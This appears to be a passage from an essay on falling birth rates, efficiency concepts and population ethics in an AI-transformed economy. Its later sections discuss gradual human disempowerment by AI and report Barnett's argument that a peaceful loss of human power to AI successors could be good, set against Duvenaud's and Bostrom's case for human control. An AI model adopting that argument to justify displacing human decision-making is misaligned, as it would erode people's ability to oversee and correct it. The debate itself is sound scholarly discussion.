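Markets for raising children are also far from complete. A couple who will want a home in 2070 can't bid for land today. An investor could hold land to sell to them later, but would do so only if they expected such couples to exist and have money. If high prices persuade the couples' grandparents to stop at one child, some of those buyers will never be born, and their absence won't appear as unmet demand in any market.

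People also cannot buy insurance before birth against having parents who own no land. The economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when insurance markets like this are missing, price changes can cause real inefficiency, because they hit people who could not protect themselves.

*Property rights and efficiency in OLG models with endogenous fertility* (Schoonbroodt and Tertilt, 2013) studies another missing trade, between parents and the children they might have. In its simplest example, people get no pleasure from children, each child costs something to raise, and production requires both savings and workers. If children keep all their wages, people gain nothing from having them, so nobody does. When this generation is old, there are no workers, so nothing is produced and its savings are worthless.

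All the parents would be better off if each had children who later gave them part of their wages. But an unborn child can't sign a contract to do this, and once born it has no reason to. If the law gave parents a claim to part of each child's wages, they would have children until the return (the amount claimed divided by the cost of raising a child) matched the interest rate on savings.

The example is deliberately extreme, but public pensions have a similar problem. Parents raise the workers who will pay for these pensions, yet they get no larger a pension for doing so than people without children.

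### Efficiency when the number of people can change

The usual test of efficiency, whether a change could make someone better off without making anyone worse off, requires the same people in both cases. It therefore can't be used to judge whether someone is better off for having been born, even though it seems obvious that the parents and children in this example would gain if the children existed.

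In 2007 the economists Mikhail Golosov, Larry Jones and Michèle Tertilt proposed two replacements for Pareto efficiency. An outcome is A-efficient if no feasible alternative makes some of the people who are alive in both outcomes better off and none of them worse off. P-efficiency counts everyone who could exist, so it requires assigning a level of welfare to people who are never born.

Suppose that a parent and one possible child face only three outcomes, with invented levels of welfare.

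| Outcome | Parent's welfare | Child's welfare | A-efficient? | P-efficient if an unborn child counts as 0? | P-efficient if an unborn child counts as 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child keeps all its wages | 10 | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| No child | 11 | does not exist | No | No | Yes |
| Child shares its wages with the parent | 12 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When the child keeps all its wages, the outcome is P-efficient but not A-efficient. The parent would be better off with no child, and A-efficiency leaves the child out of the comparison because it would not exist in that alternative. P-efficiency includes the child, whose fall from 5 to 0 counts as a loss.

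If an unborn child counts as 0, having no child is inefficient under both concepts, since the parent could have 12 instead of 11 and the child would gain too. Yet the parent will remain childless if the law lets the child keep its wages. In their full model, Schoonbroodt and Tertilt show that the same failure can occur when parents love their children and enjoy having them. The law sets a minimum that parents must pass on to each child. The number of births is efficient under both concepts if parents want to give at least that much anyway, and too low if they would prefer to give less or to take some of the child's income. Parents who plan to leave an inheritance therefore don't face this problem.

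*Efficiency with endogenous population growth* (Pérez-Nievas, 2023) objects that these results assume too much about the unborn. It treats the welfare assigned to an unborn person as a threshold below which adding a person makes society worse. It also sets this threshold at least as high as the welfare of people already alive in the same generation. If the other children in the example have a welfare of 4, the birth of a child with a welfare of 3 no longer counts as an improvement. By this standard, many low birth rates that Schoonbroodt and Tertilt call inefficient are efficient.

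Pérez-Nievas also cites Cordoba and Liu's result that when resources such as land are fixed, both A-efficiency and the usual version of P-efficiency lead to Malthusian stagnation, in which incomes never rise. Both concepts favour adding people whenever those already alive don't lose by it, however poor the new people are. Anyone who uses these concepts to condemn a shrinking population would have to explain why they don't also recommend a crowded, poor one.

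AI would weaken the case based on wages. If machines made human work almost worthless, a child would have no wages to share, and the last row of the table would no longer apply. Having no child would then be efficient by every measure in the table. Any argument that births were too low would have to rest on benefits such as the valley's school, or on the value of the child's own life.

### The freedom not to have children

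Even if births were found to be inefficiently low, that would not give anyone a right to make a woman have a child. UNFPA's *The fertility fallacy* (2025) calls having no children "a valid, legitimate choice" that deserves protection from stigma and pressure. The liberal argument behind this is that pregnancy and parenthood take over a person's body and years of their life, so other people's interest in more births can justify helping those who want children but not forcing those who don't.

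Pressure to have children is also common. In UNFPA's 14-country survey, one in five people said someone had pressured them to have a child they didn't want, and about one in three said they or their partner had experienced an unintended pregnancy. Better contraception would reduce such pregnancies and probably lower births. Respecting people's choices therefore can't guarantee any particular fertility rate, and a government that aims at a rate has a motive to restrict choice, as Romania did. UNFPA also says people become less willing to have children when they think a policy threatens their reproductive rights.

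UNFPA's *The real fertility crisis* describes the alternative aim as giving people the means to decide freely how many children to have and when. Those means include affordable housing, secure incomes, childcare and fertility treatment as well as contraception. These measures add options without punishing anyone who turns them down. Many people also ask for them. KFF, an American health research organisation, reports in *What Would Make Women More Likely to Have Children?* that four in ten women would be more likely to consider having children if they had help with childcare costs or paid leave. Both ranked above cash payments. The effect on births would be much smaller, though, because considering a child often does not lead to having one.

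UNFPA groups baby bonuses with fertility targets, calling both largely ineffective and potentially a violation of human rights. That seems too harsh on the bonuses, because Quebec's and Spain's payments raised births somewhat and parents were free to ignore them. Targets are more dangerous because they give officials a reason to pressure people.

Still, someone has to fund a bonus. In the valley, a payment of 1,500 dollars a year for each second child would make every couple want one. If every couple paid a tax of 1,500 to fund it, they would all have a second child, keep the school and end up 2,000 better off. A neighbouring couple who wanted no children would pay the same tax and get nothing. One could reply that they will later rely on other people's children for pensions and care, but this reply would be much weaker if machines provided both. A tax on the landlords' higher rents would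 be easier to defend, because the landlords gained from the price rise.

Schoonbroodt and Tertilt's remedies raise the same conflict. The two economists show that a larger pension for people with more children can restore efficiency, whereas an ordinary pension can't. But this would leave people who never found a partner or couldn't conceive poorer in old age. In the model, a government can reach the same result by borrowing to pay parents at each birth and taxing the next generation to repay the debt. The cost then falls on the people who owe their existence to the payments, and those who had no children are spared.

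None of these payments would give the valley's couples a say over the land. They would need a vote on how much of it the company may use, or part ownership of the land. They might then keep enough homes for larger families. Or they might let the company have most of the valley, take the money and still stop at one child, in which case everyone alive would have consented to the decline in all four senses.

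## Whether a much smaller humanity would be a catastrophe

Everyone could consent to a decline that ended terribly, and a decline that nobody wanted could still leave a humanity that lived well. How bad it would be depends on where the decline stopped and who was in charge by then. Three outcomes cover most of the possibilities:

- Small and self-governing: births return to replacement when, for example, 100 million people are left, and those people still control their governments, land and machines.
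- Small and powerless: just as many people are left, but AI systems, or institutions that no longer answer to people, make the important decisions.
- Extinct: births never recover, and the last people die of old age.

A population of a hundred million is not dangerously low in itself. About 5 million people were alive ten thousand years ago, and the world did not reach a billion until about 1800, according to Mounk's podcast episode *Dean Spears & Michael Geruso on Why We Need More People*.

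### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as a danger that intelligent life from Earth will suffer "premature extinction" or lose most of its potential for good. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the word "premature" matters because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does. Bostrom counts extinction as premature if it happens before technological maturity, the stage at which productivity and control over nature are close to the highest possible.

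Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that began on Earth, including any successors. If the last human died of old age while a machine civilisation carried on, humanity in this sense would not be extinct. The outcome could still be an existential catastrophe if the machines had no conscious experience, because the future would be wealthy but, in Bostrom's word, "uninhabited". He classes this as a flawed realisation, in which intelligent life reaches technological maturity but can never achieve more than a small part of its potential value.

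A small, self-governing humanity would not meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe if it could still grow, or could achieve most of what matters without growing. A small humanity without power is harder to classify. Bostrom's closest example is a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological capabilities go unused, which he counts as an existential catastrophe unless someone reverses it. People living comfortably on a basic income would be much better off, and their situation would qualify only if it were permanent and the machines did little of value with the remaining resources.

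In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes existential catastrophe as getting locked into a bad set of futures. These include extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". Ord also distinguishes dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. One that nobody wants can arise when individually sensible choices produce a result that is bad for everyone.

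The valley that lost its school after every couple stopped at one child works this way, but it isn't a dystopia, because its people still have good lives. A powerless humanity is a stronger candidate. Companies, ministries and voters might each have a good reason to hand one more decision to a machine, until people could no longer take those decisions back. Ord's category would fit if people also hated the result and little of value remained. If they were content, the outcome might not be a dystopia, or it might be one they wanted.

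### Adding up every life

Totalism is the view that an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, added up over everyone who ever lives. Its implications for survival are clearest in a 1984 argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years.

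A war that killed 99 per cent of people today would leave about 80 million, close to the size of the small humanity described above. But Parfit's ranking depends on what the survivors do next. Bostrom calculates that a population of one billion lasting a billion years would include about 10¹⁶ lives. The table shows how much of that total other population paths would lose, assuming every life is equally good.

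| Path | Share of future lives lost |
|---|---|
| 1 billion people throughout | None |
| 100 million for 10,000 years, then 1 billion | About 0.001 per cent |
| 100 million throughout | 90 per cent |
| Extinction now | 100 per cent |

A totalist would consider a permanently small humanity nearly as bad as extinction, but a population dip lasting ten thousand years would hardly matter. If the population stayed at a tenth of the size it would otherwise have been, each life would have to be ten times as good to make up for the missing ones.

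Parfit also gave the best-known reply. If 100 million people each have a welfare of 80, the total is 8 billion. If 10 billion people each have a welfare of 1, so that their lives are barely worth living, the total is 10 billion, and the second population is better under totalism. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Totalists can answer that rival theories have implications just as hard to accept. Still, anyone who rejects the conclusion needs a different reason to object to a small population whose members live very well.

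### Counting only the people who exist

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On these views, nobody is worse off for never being conceived, so a fall in births harms only people who exist, such as couples who wanted children and old people with nobody to care for them.

This fits a common belief, which philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher John Broome objected that this neutrality is "greedy", because it can keep real harms from counting. Suppose a new law makes everyone alive slightly poorer and leads to a million extra births. The harm alone would make the world worse. But if worlds with different numbers of people can't be ranked against each other, the law as a whole doesn't count as making the world worse, even though it leaves everyone already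 alive poorer.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar view of extinction from contractualism, on which an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), she argued that people who will never exist can't reject anything, and that the loss of civilisation doesn't in itself give anyone a complaint. Living people can complain about suffering, early death and the distress of knowing that humanity is ending. If humanity died out through low births, nobody would have to die early, so only the complaints about suffering and distress would remain.

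Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that people who might exist can have a claim to exist. Their view would make extinction wrong even if everyone alive were content with it. It also seems to imply that a couple who stop at two children refuse someone's claim, though the couple's own claims over their bodies and lives could easily outweigh it.

A powerless future is also hard to condemn on person-affecting views, because of what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Different rents and jobs lead people to meet different partners and conceive at different times, so different children are born. Someone born into a powerless society in 2150 would probably never have existed if people had kept control, so the loss of control was not worse for that person, provided their life is worth living. A contractualist can avoid this result by asking what anyone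 born into that position could object to, whoever they are.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) sorts views of extinction into three groups. Equivalence views hold that extinction is only as bad as the way it happens. Further-loss views also count what is lost afterwards, and pro-extinctionist views hold that extinction would be better than survival. The first two differ especially widely over a decline in births. On an equivalence view, there would be little wrong with extinction through freely chosen small families, but on a further-loss view, it would mean losing much the same future as extinction through nuclear war, though without the killing.

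### Valuing humanity itself

A person can care about humanity's survival without wanting as many people as possible. Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity has final value (value for its own sake) and that the appropriate response is to sustain it. Someone who values elephants in this way wants the species to survive in good condition but need not want as many elephants as the planet can hold. On Frick's view, a stable humanity of 100 million could be perfectly acceptable, but extinction would be a great loss even if it hurt nobody.

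It is hard to say what must survive to avoid a catastrophe. Finneron-Burns argues in *'Humanity'* that what counts as human extinction depends partly on what people value about humans. A few thousand people in a reserve might be enough to preserve the species, if that is what has value. But they might preserve very little of the value if it lies in science, art or moral reasoning, and conscious machines that carried on those activities might preserve much of it.

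Robert Adams, another philosopher Bostrom quotes, sees humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes seeking knowledge, building a fairer society and passing on traditions. He thinks people owe this project some loyalty. His account gives a clearer reason than Frick's to object to powerlessness, because people who no longer influenced the project would no longer be carrying it out, even if it continued around them.

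In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler considered how people would feel in a world where nobody dies early but no more children are born, a scenario he borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. He predicted widespread despair. He thought cancer research and building institutions would seem pointless, and even reading and music might lose some of their appeal. If he is right, much of what people value in their own lives depends on others living after them.

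The philosopher Susan Wolf replied that people in such a world might still find good reason to comfort and care for each other. It is also unclear how far Scheffler's argument applies to a slow decline. At 1.4 children per woman, each generation is smaller than the last but still has successors, so most people would never face the situation he describes. The despair would come mainly at the end, or earlier in places where a village or language was dying out.

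The philosopher Toby Handfield likewise argues that the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He adds that impartial reasons will probably favour ending it eventually, which could leave those generations with a tragic choice.

| View | Small and self-governing | Small and powerless | Extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Nearly as bad as extinction if permanent, trivial if temporary | Depends on human numbers and on the welfare of AI systems | The worst of the three, unless AI systems have welfare |
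| Person-affecting views | Bad for people who wanted children or lack care | Bad for people who could have had more say | Bad mainly for the last generations |
| Humanity has value of its own | Acceptable | Bad if self-government is part of that value | The worst of the three |

### Stable or gently shrinking

In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso conclude that a stable world population would be better than one that keeps shrinking. But Adair Turner, who once chaired Britain's Pensions Commission, suggests in *The Case for Gradual Population Decline* (2025) that the best fertility rate for human welfare may lie between 1.6 and 1.9 children per woman. He calculates that a world rate of about 1.75 would reduce the population by roughly 30 per cent over a century.

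Spears and Geruso disagree with Turner much less about the next century than about what comes afterwards. They don't name an ideal population and accept that it may fall for some time before it settles. They object only to a decline that never ends. A century with fertility at 1.75, followed by a return to replacement, could satisfy both sides. But Turner doesn't explain how the decline would stop, and he doubts that even good policies would lift fertility in rich countries above 1.9. If the rate stayed at 1.75, the simple generation rule would bring the population below 1 billion after about 340 years and below 1 million after about 1,500.

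Part of the dispute is factual. Spears and Geruso argue that progress comes from people, so fewer people would make fewer discoveries. Turner replies that only a few thousand scientists took nuclear physics from almost nothing in 1890 to power and weapons by 1945, and that AI will make small research teams far more productive.

Turner and Geruso also disagree about pollution. Turner argues that a larger population makes it harder to cut carbon emissions, because more people need clean energy. Geruso points out in his interview with Mounk that particulate air pollution in China halved in the decade after 2013 while the population grew by 50 million. His example shows that policy can outweigh population growth. Turner could accept this and still argue that pollution would have been easier to cut with fewer people.

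Turner's most relevant argument here is that a smaller population should make homes cheaper. He cites research by Bank of Canada economists on American counties, in which immigration equal to 1 per cent of a county's population was associated with house prices 3.8 per cent higher and rents 2.2 per cent higher. Growth in the native-born population had about twice the effect. Turner also expects a smaller population to raise the wages of poorer workers.

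An AI economy would weaken the practical arguments on both sides. If machines did most research, a smaller population would slow progress less than Spears and Geruso fear. If machines also did most jobs and competed for land, a smaller population would do little to raise wages or lower rents, so the benefits Turner describes would shrink.

The remaining disagreement would be about values. Spears and Geruso ask readers to consider whether it is better if more good lives get lived, and one of their chapters is called "More good is better". Turner judges a fertility rate by how well people live, and his argument gives no separate weight to the number of lives. He also thinks a free society should leave fertility to individuals, especially women, though he wants governments to address whatever drives it very low. Spears and Geruso defend the same freedom but deny that whatever people choose "given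 the world as it is" settles which future would be best. They note that pregnancy is a free choice in both France and South Korea, yet the French birth rate is more than twice as high.

### If AI successors flourished

Turner, Spears and Geruso judge the future by how it goes for people. Matthew Barnett, who argued that wages could fall below subsistence, thinks this standard leaves out other beings that may matter just as much. In a comment on Kulveit's 2025 post *Gradual Disempowerment*, he suggested that a peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view.

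Barnett draws the opposite lesson from Duvenaud's example of the English aristocracy. The aristocrats lost influence as a class, yet most people don't see this as a tragedy, because individual aristocrats were not necessarily worse off and many other people gained. If AI systems are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake, they would resemble the people who gained. Barnett also compares them to children, whom most people are glad to see grow up and pursue their own goals, as long as they do so peacefully and lawfully.

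Another commenter asked what people could offer in trade once machines did everything better, and what "lawfully" would mean once people had lost their influence over the law. Barnett answered that people could live off their property, as retirees do. He added that every individual today is far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet the law protects them. The commenter was not persuaded, and asked whether chimpanzees could ever have used a law to keep humans out of their forests. Barnett's comparison with today is only partly reassuring, because the people who now make and enforce the law also need its protection. Powerful AI systems might need laws among themselves but have no reason to include people.

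Duvenaud responds to this kind of argument in the 80,000 Hours interview by saying that people should keep the power to decide. If they later concluded that a civilisation of artificial minds would be wonderful, they could create it. If they lost control first, competition would determine the outcome, and he expects it to favour "locust-like beings" that grow for the sake of growing. He would also be surprised if the best possible future for other beings required people to die or live badly.

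Rob Wiblin pointed out Duvenaud's assumption that what is good depends on what people think. If some things are valuable whatever anyone believes, machines could achieve them without any human's approval. Duvenaud called this a "weird corner case". Bostrom defends keeping control without relying on Duvenaud's assumption. He argues that because people may be badly wrong about what is valuable, they should preserve their ability to learn more and change course.

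Human control isn't neutral if AI systems have interests, which is the weakness in Duvenaud's position. Humans would be deciding how much AI systems deserve, much as English aristocrats would have liked to keep deciding how much everyone else deserved. A self-governing humanity could commit enormous wrongs if AI systems can suffer and people refuse to recognise it. But if AI systems feel nothing, Barnett's flourishing civilisation is the future Bostrom describes, in which there is great wealth and no one to experience it.

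For a totalist, even a small chance that AI systems have welfare could outweigh the loss of human lives. Suppose the chance is 1 per cent, and the land that supports one person could support a thousand artificial minds, each as well off as that person if it can feel at all. The expected gain from giving the land to machines is then ten lives for each human life lost. Many people would take this as a reason to distrust totalism. It is also a reason to find out whether AI systems have welfare before doing anything irreversible, since waiting a century would lose very little of the welfare possible over a billion years.

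Barnett defends a loss of relative power, which doesn't require fewer births. If supporting people is as cheap as Davidson expects, a flourishing machine civilisation could easily leave people enough resources to raise families.

### Ranking this danger against others

Bostrom grades a risk by its scope (how many people and generations it affects), its severity and its probability. To compare rising costs with dangers such as an engineered pandemic or a sudden AI takeover, it helps to ask five questions:

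- Probability: how likely is the outcome, and how much of that chance comes from AI raising the cost of children?
- Severity: how much would be lost if the outcome lasted?
- Reversibility: could later generations undo it?
- Warning time: how long would people have between clear signs of the danger and the point where they could no longer act?
- Who is wronged: who would have a justified complaint?

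| Criterion | Small and self-governing | Small and powerless | Extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Unknown; births must fall far and then recover | Unknown; people must also lose power | Very low; births must stay low in every group for centuries |
| Severity | Slight or enormous, depending on how much numbers matter | High if self-government matters or AI systems feel nothing | Highest on most views |
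| Reversibility | Possible over centuries | Doubtful, because others would decide | None |
| Warning time | Decades or longer | Perhaps only years before power is lost | Centuries |
| Who is wronged | Couples priced out of having children, and AI systems if people mistreat them | Everyone governed without a say | The last generations, and perhaps people who never exist |

Nobody has published a probability that the rising cost of raising children will lead to any of these outcomes. According to the 80,000 Hours summary, Duvenaud estimates a 70 to 80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. Falling births change a population too slowly to account for much of that figure.

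Reversing a decline would take a long time even for people in full control. A population of 100 million would need about 750 years to return to 8 billion at 2.5 children per woman, or about 370 years at three. It would also need land, which people without power might be unable to get back.

How population decline ranks against extinction risks depends heavily on values. Suppose that a pandemic has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that rising costs have a 10 per cent chance of permanently shrinking a population of a billion to a tenth of its size, with people still in control. For a totalist, the shrinkage is worse, because its expected loss is 9 per cent of all future lives and the pandemic's is 1 per cent, but if the population would recover within ten thousand years, the pandemic is far worse. The pandemic is also worse on Frick's view, because only it could end humanity, and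 on person-affecting views, because only it would kill anyone.

So if people remain in control, rising costs are a higher priority than a serious extinction risk only for someone who cares a great deal about how many people there are and expects the population decline to last. An outcome in which people are powerless deserves higher priority, because more of these views count it as a serious loss and people might be unable to reverse it.

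Slow population decline gives early warning, which makes it less urgent only if people can still act on that warning. Statisticians count births every year, and Spears and Geruso say there is no immediate crisis because the world has "a few decades" to respond. But people could lose their practical power long before the population had fallen much. Duvenaud wants better forecasting, coordination and government in place before that happens. Any lasting rights to land or income that families will need in a shrinking world would therefore have to be secured while governments still depend on their citizens.
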